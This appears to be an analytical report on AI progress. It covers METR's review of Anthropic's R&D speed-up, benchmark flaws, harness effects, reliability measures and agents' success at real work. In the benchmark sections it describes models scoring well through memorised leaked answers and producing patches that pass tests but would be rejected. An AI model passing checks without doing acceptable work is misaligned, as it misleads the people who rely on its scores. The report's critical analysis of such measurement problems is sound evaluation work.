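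AI has very probably contributed to the speed-up. Staff interviews, the volume of code and the automation ratings all support this, though each is weak evidence by itself. The effect has grown as the models have improved. METR's claim that AI caused most of the speed-up is plausible but unproven, because it depends on evidence outsiders cannot see and on a decision about how to count computing power.

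### Anthropic's account and METR's companion review

In an August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post, adds that the report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly. Anthropic still did not consider this a doubling of the pace before AI assistance, as its safety policy defines it.

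METR's *Updates* dates METR's review of the report's section on automated R&D to 5 November, the same day as the larger assessment. The reviewers compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. According to KSL, they concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

Anthropic's most specific statement, made in August, could still be accurate even if the report as a whole understated how fast the models were improving. Research being twice as fast as it would be without AI is different from its being twice as fast as a year ago. METR attributes to AI an increase in pace of about 1.7-fold by October, which is less than a doubling.

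METR had made a related criticism of the February risk report, which was that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR now describes a situation close to that, since researchers still direct the work and no measured part of it runs without them.

Anthropic's published estimates rose quickly after August. The company put the speed-up at at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, and at 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. A system card may cover different models from METR's assessment, so the increase between documents does not measure how much progress sped up during those weeks.

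Anthropic's own policy calls a doubling dramatic, even if AI does not account for the whole increase. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed this threshold. METR's published estimate of 1.9 is just short of two, and its interval includes values on both sides of two, so the estimate alone is not enough to tell. The answer also depends on the baseline. The policy uses the fastest earlier rate, which may be higher than the average rate METR uses. If it is, the ratio would be lower under the policy.

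McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". On 5 November he promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis, including its position under the policy.

### A late gain from reasoning models?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't require AI to be speeding up research. OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have made the same gain from reasoning training, but later. The sizes of the speedups fit this explanation well. Epoch AI estimates that frontier progress sped up by a factor of about 1.9 in 2024, and METR finds the same factor for Anthropic. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic has only reached a pace that OpenAI had already reached.

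Epoch AI's public index allows a rough check.

| Claude model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 23 |

If Anthropic had missed the gain from reasoning training until late 2025, its models should have improved until then at roughly the industry's old pace of 8 points a year. Instead, they improved by about 14 points a year, close to the frontier's pace since 2024. Most of the gain had therefore reached Anthropic before the second break, so a late arrival of that gain can hardly explain a further doubling.

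A weaker version of the objection still has some force, because about a quarter of Anthropic's 12.5-point gain from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 was catching up. Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro when Anthropic released it, and by June Fable 5 had set the record. Without the catching up, the pace would have been about 17 points a year instead of 23. The scores are also uncertain. At the lower end of Fable 5's interval, the whole gain shrinks to about 9 points, which also works out to about 17 points a year.

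Todd had considered both catching up with rivals and a one-time increase in training compute as explanations for Anthropic's jump in early 2026. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against the second explanation. Catching up can explain part of the gain until June, but much less of the gain after that, since a company at the front has no rivals left to catch up with. METR's estimate rose when it added the models that Anthropic trained from July onwards. However, rivals may have had stronger unreleased models at the time, in which case Anthropic could still have been catching up.

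### From one company to the industry

METR examined only Anthropic, so its results do not show that other developers have sped up. McCandlish's reason for the redactions suggests that companies differ. Rivals already know that coding agents save time, so a description of what drives the speed-up could help them only if Anthropic has methods they lack. But OpenAI also reports that agents complete a growing share of its internal research tasks, so AI probably helps researchers at more than one company.

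METR's result is consistent with the public frontier having advanced at roughly its old pace up to September. For most of that period, Anthropic did not set the records, and models it had not yet released could not affect them.

If Anthropic keeps up a doubled pace and continues to release its best models, the effect should eventually appear in the public index. Double the pace before November 2025 would be about 28 points a year on Epoch AI's scale. From Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June, the frontier would reach about 176 by the end of November, compared with about 169 at the old pace. Globaia's reported figure of 174 is closer to the faster path, but it is uncertain, and a strong model from another company could produce it as easily as one from Anthropic.

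## What can a record benchmark score hide?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's version of it and METR's time horizon all depend on benchmark scores, so faults in the benchmarks can affect estimates of the pace of progress. An error that affects every model equally leaves the trend intact. Faults that affect old and new models unequally are more harmful, because they can create the appearance of an acceleration that did not happen or hide one that did.

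### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test for coding agents. Its 500 tasks come from problems that people reported in 12 public software projects and that maintainers later fixed. As Epoch AI explains, a model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the problem, and must write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. Automated tests then check that the patch solves the problem without breaking anything that worked before.

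In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks that models had often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark, even if every task outside the audit is sound. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, but in September it too rated the benchmark as flawed.

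Such errors distort scores more as models improve. If the tests for 80 of the 500 tasks reject every solution except the original one, they cause at most 80 of the 250 failures of a model that solves 250 tasks, but may cause 80 of the 100 failures of a model that solves 400. From then on the score levels off, as it did on MMLU, even if models keep improving.

Leaked answers, by contrast, inflate scores. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, which is hard to avoid when both the problems and their fixes are public. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass even a test that wrongly rejects every other solution. If newer models were trained on more of the answers, their scores rise faster than their ability. Faulty tests therefore hide progress on SWE-bench Verified while leaked answers exaggerate it, and it is impossible to tell from the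 scores alone which effect is larger. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

### Passing the tests without doing acceptable work

Even a sound test checks only part of what makes a patch good. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They decided whether they would accept each patch into their project, without knowing whether it came from a person or a model. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the automated tests.

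Maintainers also disagree about what is acceptable, so the researchers mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had once accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR scored the models relative to that figure, so a model whose patches were approved on 34% of the tasks would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader.

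Reviewers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed only a few more reviews than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were about style, whereas the older model had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

Each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the maintainer's comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The comparison shows how much a score overstates what an agent delivers without feedback or better instructions.

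For the pace of progress, the size of the gap between automated scores and human reviewers' scores matters less than whether it is growing. Reviewers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated scores (standard error 5.5), a finding METR calls weak. When METR kept only the models that had set records, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a difference.

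The blog Entropic Thoughts goes further and concludes from the same data that language models had not become better at programming for over a year. Its evidence is that a flat line predicts the share of patches that maintainers accept slightly better than a rising one does. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out before the winter in which many programmers noticed an improvement.

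In the same review data, Sonnet 4.5's time horizon falls from about 50 minutes to about 8 when maintainers' decisions replace the automated tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. That sixfold reduction equals about 2.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at a seven-month doubling time. If the reduction is the same for every model, the doubling time doesn't change, but agents reach each level of useful work that much later than the benchmark suggests.

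Maintainers also checked 31 patches that had failed the automated tests. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a valid fix for only one of them. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, but the difference probably comes from how the tasks were chosen. METR looked at failed patches by models from 2024 and 2025, and most of those patches were wrong. OpenAI looked at tasks that models kept failing, where faulty tests are much more common.

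### Two scores for the same model on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that an agent has to explore to work out the goal and how the game works. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gave the same model, GPT-6 Astra, a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The lower score comes from a standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different developers. The higher one comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. This helps a lot in a game that takes hundreds of moves, because an agent that loses what it has learned has to work out the rules again. The run cost about $19,000.

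OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% figure and calls the benchmark saturated. In the software company Vellum's copy of the announcement's table, the next best score is 30.2%, for Claude Opus 5, released in July. A reader would infer a gain of about 70 points in six weeks. On ARC Prize's like-for-like figure, the gain is 32.5 points, which is still very large. More than half of the apparent gain therefore comes from the change of harness.

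Both scores are valid. The 99.9% matters to customers who can use the better harness, and harnesses are part of what developers improve, so that score belongs in a comparison of products. Measuring how fast the models themselves improve requires running old and new models in equally good harnesses. The older models might also gain a great deal from a better harness, so until someone tests this, that measurement should use the lower score.

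### When a test runs out of hard questions

Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%, and then solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. A model can't get credit for a right answer when the answer key is wrong, so the original set made every model look worse. The corrections explain only a small part of the rise from 5% to 98%, but they show that even expert-written questions need checking.

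On the corrected set, Vellum lists Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%, Claude Fable 5 at 87.8% and Astra at 97.6%. These percentages match 30, 36 and 40 solved problems out of 41, so Astra's record is one problem short of a perfect score. The other two of the 43 problems probably did not count, perhaps because they were used as public examples.

Astra missed only one problem, so even a much stronger model could improve on its score by at most one problem, and the score gives little information about how far ahead Astra is. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, capability depends on the odds of success, which were 36 to 5 for Fable 5 and 40 to 1 for Astra. If Astra had missed one more problem, its odds would have been 39 to 2, and the implied gain over Fable 5 would have been about two fifths smaller. If it had missed none, the formula would give no finite value for the gain.

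Vellum also reports Epoch AI's disclosure that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This does not prove that the access helped Astra, but it makes comparisons with other developers' models less reliable.

The same has happened with coding tests. Vals AI stopped adding new models to *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, its results page for a test of command-line work, once version 4.0 replaced it. The best three models had scored 87.6%, 87.3% and 85.8%. The site Artificial Analysis lists a record of 67.2% on version 4.0. Plotting both versions as one series would show the record falling by about 20 points, although the models had not become worse.

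Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, holds that record, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. On a November 2026 test of everyday errands, Kimi came tenth out of twelve, with 35.4%. A record can therefore reflect the choice of test more than the model.

### The same errand three times

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on everyday errands. The researchers took more than 10 million requests that people had made to personal AI assistants, grouped them by subject, and had developers write 100 tasks based on common kinds of request. The agent works in a folder with a median of 188 files, some outdated or irrelevant. One task asks for a restaurant that four friends can reach, afford and eat at. A saved web page lists one candidate as open, but an email shows that it has a private booking that evening.

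The researchers tested 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort. They left out one model in one harness and ran every other combination three times on each task, for a total of 53,100 runs. A run passes only if it meets every item on a checklist of five to 13 items. About half of the items concern safety, such as not revealing private information in a reply.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, succeeding in 62.5% of single attempts. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and in all three on 48.8%, averaged over harnesses and effort levels.

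If each attempt independently had a 62.5% chance of success, Astra would fail all three attempts on 5.3% of tasks (0.375³), succeed at least once on 94.7%, and succeed all three times on 24.4% (0.625³). The real figures are much closer together. Because the single-attempt rate is an average over the same runs, the three published percentages also determine how often Astra succeeded exactly once or twice.

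| Successes in three attempts | Expected with independent attempts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |

Astra's failures are concentrated on particular tasks. It completes about half of the tasks in all three attempts and about a quarter in none. Retrying is therefore much less useful than the single-attempt success rate of 62.5% suggests, because a second attempt succeeds only about 23% of the time after a failed first one. A success is also a stronger sign that Astra will succeed again, with the next attempt succeeding about 86% of the time.

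This pattern might be convenient for someone who gives an agent the same tasks every week, because a few trials show which ones are safe to delegate, but it is less convenient when every task is new. Three attempts help only if the user can tell which result is good, and checking a bill or a travel plan may take as long as doing the work.

### How far to trust ShellBench's grades

GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the 12 competing models, graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and code tests graded the other ten. To check its grading, the researchers had people grade 290 checklist items without seeing its verdicts. It agreed with them on 89.9% of the 278 items that had a clear human verdict. People confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so its fails were less reliable.

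Small errors by the judge add up because a single failed item fails the whole run. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of the items a run had met, it would fail a perfect eight-item result about 15% of the time. Nobody has measured this error for complete runs. When the researchers had the judge grade 40 unchanged results repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Some of Astra's inconsistency between attempts may therefore come from the judge.

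A score also depends on what the checklist requires. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the files that supported the choice. The user had asked for those names, so the grade is defensible, but most people would call that a different kind of failure from sending four friends to a closed restaurant. When Koc and colleagues dropped the checklist items about naming sources and about outdated information, Astra's score rose from 62.5% to 74.7% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 35.4% to 58.3%. Astra's lead shrank from 27 points to 16.

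A correct result can also hide a safety failure. Of the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness item, 9.9% failed a safety item. In a task about freight charges, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. However, the safety figures don't measure danger alone, because several of the items that models failed most often also count omissions as failures, such as a plan that doesn't mention who will collect a child from school.

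Harnesses made much less difference on ShellBench than on ARC-AGI-3. The five harnesses' average scores ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across the models tested in all five. Individual models varied more, and Astra ranged from 55.4% in Claude Code to 65.3% in a simple harness called Pi. The harness probably matters less than in a long game because ShellBench tasks are short, with a median running time of one to three minutes, so an agent has little to remember.

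The record means little on this test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4%, but scores commonly differ by about two points when the same model repeats the test. An attempt cost an estimated $1.10 with Astra and $0.19 with Sol. Over 100 attempts, the record holder costs about $91 more and completes about one more task.

### Easy questions and long assignments

Google DeepMind published a test on 24 November 2026 of how often models fail at things almost anyone can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 short questions in groups of four similar ones. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. A model passes a group only if it answers all four questions correctly in each of four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total.

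The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. On the strict measure, they passed 80.5% to 92.4% of the groups, with an average of 85.8%. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row in only 61% of cases, so here too the errors are concentrated on particular questions. Faulty visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

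These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures to look absurd.

The strict measure also delays saturation. The top five models already scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough, so a conventional benchmark made from the same questions would have been saturated at release. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 questions private to guard against leaks, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

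Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, tests the opposite end of the range. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that the test has 1,490 assignments from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries, such as preparing a legal filing or designing a manufactured part. Each assignment would take a person hours to weeks. The test counts only complete and correct results.

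OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 did best, completing 26.2% of the assignments. It completed 8.6% of the hardest ones, where the average for all systems was 2.6% and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 completed none. Spending more did not solve the problem, since one setup used $630 worth of computing power and still succeeded only 2.9% of the time.

GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and the latest Claude models, so these results describe the agents available that spring. They are a useful contrast to the records of the same period, but a single round of scores can't show how fast agents are improving. Because scores on Agents' Last Exam are still low, it can measure improvement for longer than a test on which the leading model has one problem left to solve, provided it keeps its tasks and its strict grading.

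### Is a 50% success rate too low a bar?

METR's headline time horizon measures what models can achieve half the time. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about rapid AI progress, objects that this kind of measure ignores reliability. Few employers would keep an assistant who failed half their assignments, and a model that can do a task once may be far from able to do it every time.

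*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives an extreme example of inconsistent performance. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has each model attempt 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once but only 17.6% of them every time. A score that counted only its best attempt at each task would have hidden the fact that it sometimes failed on most of the tasks it could solve.

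One reply to Marcus is that scores also rise on stricter measures. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 22.0% of the tasks in all 20 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a few months later, solved 46.9%. Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%, but second on tasks solved in all 20. If each attempt at every task had an independent 58.3% chance of success, Astra would solve only about one task in 50,000 all 20 times, so it must have mastered a large set of tasks while failing most attempts at the rest.

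ShellBench results show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 37.9% of single attempts and succeeded on all three attempts for 18.5% of tasks. Astra scored 62.5% and 48.8%, so its lead was proportionally much larger on the stricter measure. The stronger models in this test are more consistent as well as more capable. However, these models come from the same few months, and comparing them can't replace tracking one measure over several years.

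METR's 80% horizon comes closest to such a record. It rose unevenly, but its total gain up to Claude Mythos Preview was large, so progress over the past two years would still have looked fast under a stricter bar.

Marcus's objection is stronger as a point about the level of performance. METR's formula can be used to estimate horizons at success rates for which METR publishes no figures. For Opus 4.5, which has a 50% horizon of almost five hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of less than ten seconds. That horizon would have to double about nine times to reach one hour, which would take three years even at a four-month doubling time. The exact figure is unreliable, because the curve may have a different shape at the extremes and because faulty tasks make a measured success rate of 99% almost impossible. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, a model that scores 99% has probably memorised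 some answers.

So the objection is more about how far agents are from dependable work than about whether they are improving faster. A fixed reliability threshold, however high, changes the date when agents can complete tasks of a given length. It changes the pace of progress only if reliability improves at a different rate from peak ability. ShellBench and Humanity's First Exam could measure that difference directly, but both appeared in November 2026 and each has only one set of results so far.

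## What do agents achieve in real work?

Companies that build agents record the ordinary work their own staff delegate to them, and OpenAI and Google published some of these records in autumn 2026. The records come closer than benchmark scores to showing whether agents do more useful work than they did a few months ago. But they are harder to interpret, because staff choose which tasks to delegate and may choose differently as the agents improve.

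### OpenAI's records of delegated tasks

OpenAI published its latest figures on 18 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents' unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, OpenAI estimates that it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which means the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

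Task lengths and outcomes are both estimates. OpenAI said in its September report that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose the classifier counts 32 successes and 38 failures among 100 tasks and cannot decide about the other 30. The published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

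The September report also counted a task as a success even if a person had stepped in. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. The November figures are for tasks that agents finished alone, and OpenAI had updated its method since September, so a chart combining the two reports would mix different measures.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian press report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

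| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that serve models to users | 25% |

With differences this large, a change in the mix of tasks can change the overall rate even if the agents stay the same. If 40% of delegated tasks were monitoring and 60% were writing serving code, agents would complete 47% of them. If the shares were reversed, they would complete 57%. That gain, 11 percentage points when calculated before rounding, is about half the reported rise for two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

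The success rates could also understate how much the agents improved if the tasks within each length range became harder. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents more high-level and longer tasks than before.

The volume of delegated work grew much faster than the success rate. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The October figure was 62% higher than September's. Daily use by the researcher at the 90th percentile rose from over $7,000 to $23,000. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so these sums indicate volume better than cost.

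Agents' running time also rose, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher every calendar day in October, 11 times as much as in May. That month, two thirds of researchers had four or more agents running at once at peak times. The amount of finished work has probably grown much faster than the success rate, although failed attempts also use agent time.

### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

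In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented Google's new model on 30 September as a model for real-world coding, office work and cyber defence. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the release included a chart of success by task length that closely resembled OpenAI's but covered only one period.

Naam used the two companies' data to estimate that agents complete 80% of tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The time horizons he calculated from the models' scores on the Epoch index were 41 and 33 times longer, or about six and nine hours. He concludes that the well-known charts are badly misleading about what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing.

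Naam's 16 minutes already include a correction in the agents' favour. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for times when researchers give an agent an unclear or unsolvable task, or when the tools it depends on are broken.

The nine hours, however, are a projection based on the five-points-per-doubling rule of thumb, which may not hold for tasks this long. In spring, METR measured an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI, a gap less than half as wide as the one based on nine hours, although OpenAI's newest models may be stronger than Mythos Preview.

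The two sides also measure human time differently. METR describes its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelancer with little or no knowledge of the project could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code would often be much faster, by up to ten times according to Naam. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of its own researchers would need, the same work counts as a shorter task at OpenAI than on METR's scale. A threefold difference in human speed would reduce the 15-fold gap to fivefold, and a tenfold difference would reduce it to 1.5-fold. Naam accepts this but replies that his gaps are well over tenfold, which is true only of the projected figures.

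Gaps this large between kinds of work are also not unusual. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, according to its note on the limitations of time horizons (METR, 2026). The note also cites SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark on which OpenAI found no link between a job's price and the model's chance of success, although expensive jobs presumably take people longer. Outside METR's own tasks, the time a task takes people may be a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

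A single horizon for all of OpenAI's work therefore hides large differences between types of work. Agents already come within a percentage point of 80% on monitoring but are far below it on serving code.

Agents can complete some tasks far longer than their 80% horizon of 16 minutes. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes a test by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours, at a computing cost of $251, and built a software package that would have taken human engineers between two and 17 weeks. A single success doesn't show how often agents succeed at projects like this, and people tend to report the ones that worked.

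### Is the gap growing?

Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for judging the pace of progress than the size of the gap does. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. The evidence for this widening comes only from OpenAI, because Google's chart covers a single period.

OpenAI's two headline success rates allow a rough check. Two points are enough to fit METR's curve, so it can be fitted to the rates for each month. For this fit, tasks of two to four hours are counted as 2 hours 50 minutes, and tasks of four to eight hours as 5 hours 40 minutes.

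| Success rate | Time horizon in March | Time horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At the 50% success threshold, agents improved faster than METR's original seven-month doubling trend but more slowly than the trend since 2024. At the 80% threshold, they barely improved. Naam and those who see rapid progress can therefore both cite the same four percentages as support.

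The 80% row is much less reliable, because it requires extrapolating the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The 80% horizon would be 28 minutes if agents had completed 32% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, and less than seven minutes if they had completed 38%. The 50% horizon would stay between about 2 hours and 2 hours 20 minutes in either case. The table's 16 minutes probably matches Naam's figure by coincidence, since his includes a correction.

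Unsolvable tasks could also hold back the 80% horizon while agents improve. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon on solvable tasks doubles from one hour to two. Its users respond by becoming more ambitious and careless, and the share of tasks that no agent could complete rises from 5% to 15%. If doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, and the unsolvable share is the same at every length, the agent's 80% horizon across all tasks falls from about 11 minutes to 7.5.

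| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon on solvable tasks | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Share of unsolvable tasks | 5% | 15% |
| Measured 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Measured 80% horizon | 11 minutes | 8 minutes |

The measured 80% horizon falls even though the agent has become twice as good. Because the agent cannot solve 15% of the tasks, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it is that reliable only on very short tasks. Applying the same correction to every month would not remove this effect. It is unknown whether the share of unsolvable tasks at OpenAI really rose, but the shift towards higher-level tasks makes a rise plausible.

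The way researchers build benchmarks lends some support to Naam's argument. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. Scores on such tasks can rise faster than success at work as a whole, which also includes tasks that agents mastered long ago and tasks they won't manage for years.

Naam is right that agents are much less dependable in daily research than the benchmark charts suggest. His claim that the gap is widening is weaker, since it depends on five months of data from one company and on the part of the success curve that is hardest to estimate. At the 50% success level, the OpenAI figures show agents improving quickly at real work too.

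### How much faster do people work?

Success rates measure how well agents perform, but employers care more about how much people get done with them. This is hard to measure, mainly because users are poor judges of their own speed.

METR showed this in early 2025 with a trial that randomly decided, for each task, whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. The AI tools of the time slowed them down. Yet when METR asked the 16 developers afterwards, they overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average, which is enough to make someone who was 20% slower feel 20% faster.

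The trial is weak evidence about the agents of 2026, and METR has since repeated it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up, but gives no firm number because better agents had made the experiment unreliable.

One problem was that some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, because they expected AI to help a great deal and did not want to risk having to work without it. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on six tasks and 60% on four others, an average of 30%. If the developer withholds those four, the measured saving is only 10%.

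The other problem was that developers had begun to run several agents at once. A developer who finishes three one-hour tasks side by side in 90 minutes has done three hours' work in half the time, but a trial that times each task from start to finish would record each one as taking 50% longer. Both problems make AI look less useful than it is, and both get worse as agents improve, so a series of such trials could miss an acceleration entirely.

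METR therefore also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much AI had changed their work. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. One question asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

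AI can increase people's speed more than the value of what they produce, because it changes what they choose to do. For example, a researcher might spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week on important work that would have taken 45 hours without AI, and the other 10 on charts and dashboards that would have taken 75. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is right that she works three times as fast. But she would never have spent 75 hours on dashboards. If they are worth as much to her team as 15 hours of her usual work, she has produced 60 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, or 1.5 times as much as without AI.

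The respondents may still have overstated their gains. METR reviewed the seven people who had answered "ten times" or more to at least two of the value questions. It could examine the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know the results of the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample was also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email answered, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

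If respondents exaggerated the value gain consistently, this would have little effect on the estimated pace of change. They answered the same question for each year, putting the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expecting 2.5 times in March 2027. On these figures, the total value of a person's work grew by about half in the first year and would grow by a quarter in the second. However, respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and they may remember their old tools as worse than they were.

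In an OpenAI survey of 101 members of its research organisation, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff for three months to keep the best coding agents. If output is proportional to the number of people, agents would have to make each remaining member about 1.7 times as productive for the smaller team to match the full team working without them. This gain is within METR's range for value and far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. The trade was hypothetical, so respondents may have overstated how many colleagues they would give up.

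### Why more code brings fewer extra products

Some studies avoid the problem of self-reports by counting what people produce. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests among 802 developers had reached 2.09 times the baseline. In September, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%.

The second result is what one would expect if writing code is only part of making software. A rise of 180% means 2.8 times as much code activity. If coding takes up 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, a release takes 77% as long, so a team can publish 1.3 times as many. Even if coding took no time, the team could publish only about 1.6 times as many.

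The rest of the work may also slow down. Suppose a project receives 10 pull requests a week and its maintainers have time to review 12. If agents help contributors submit 21 a week, the maintainers can still review only 12, so output rises by at most 20%, the backlog grows by nine a week, and contributors wait longer for an answer. Many patches that pass automated tests are not good enough to merge, so some of the extra submissions also use up review time without adding anything to the product.

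The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sees this as normal. A year earlier, he writes, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams that have since reached that point release software moderately faster, but it remains unclear whether users are much better off, and teams are still discovering problems with code quality, maintenance and burnout. He expects people to keep doing the work that connects one task to the next, which is hard to describe well enough to hand over. Human work would then remain the bottleneck even if agents could do every task that someone can specify.

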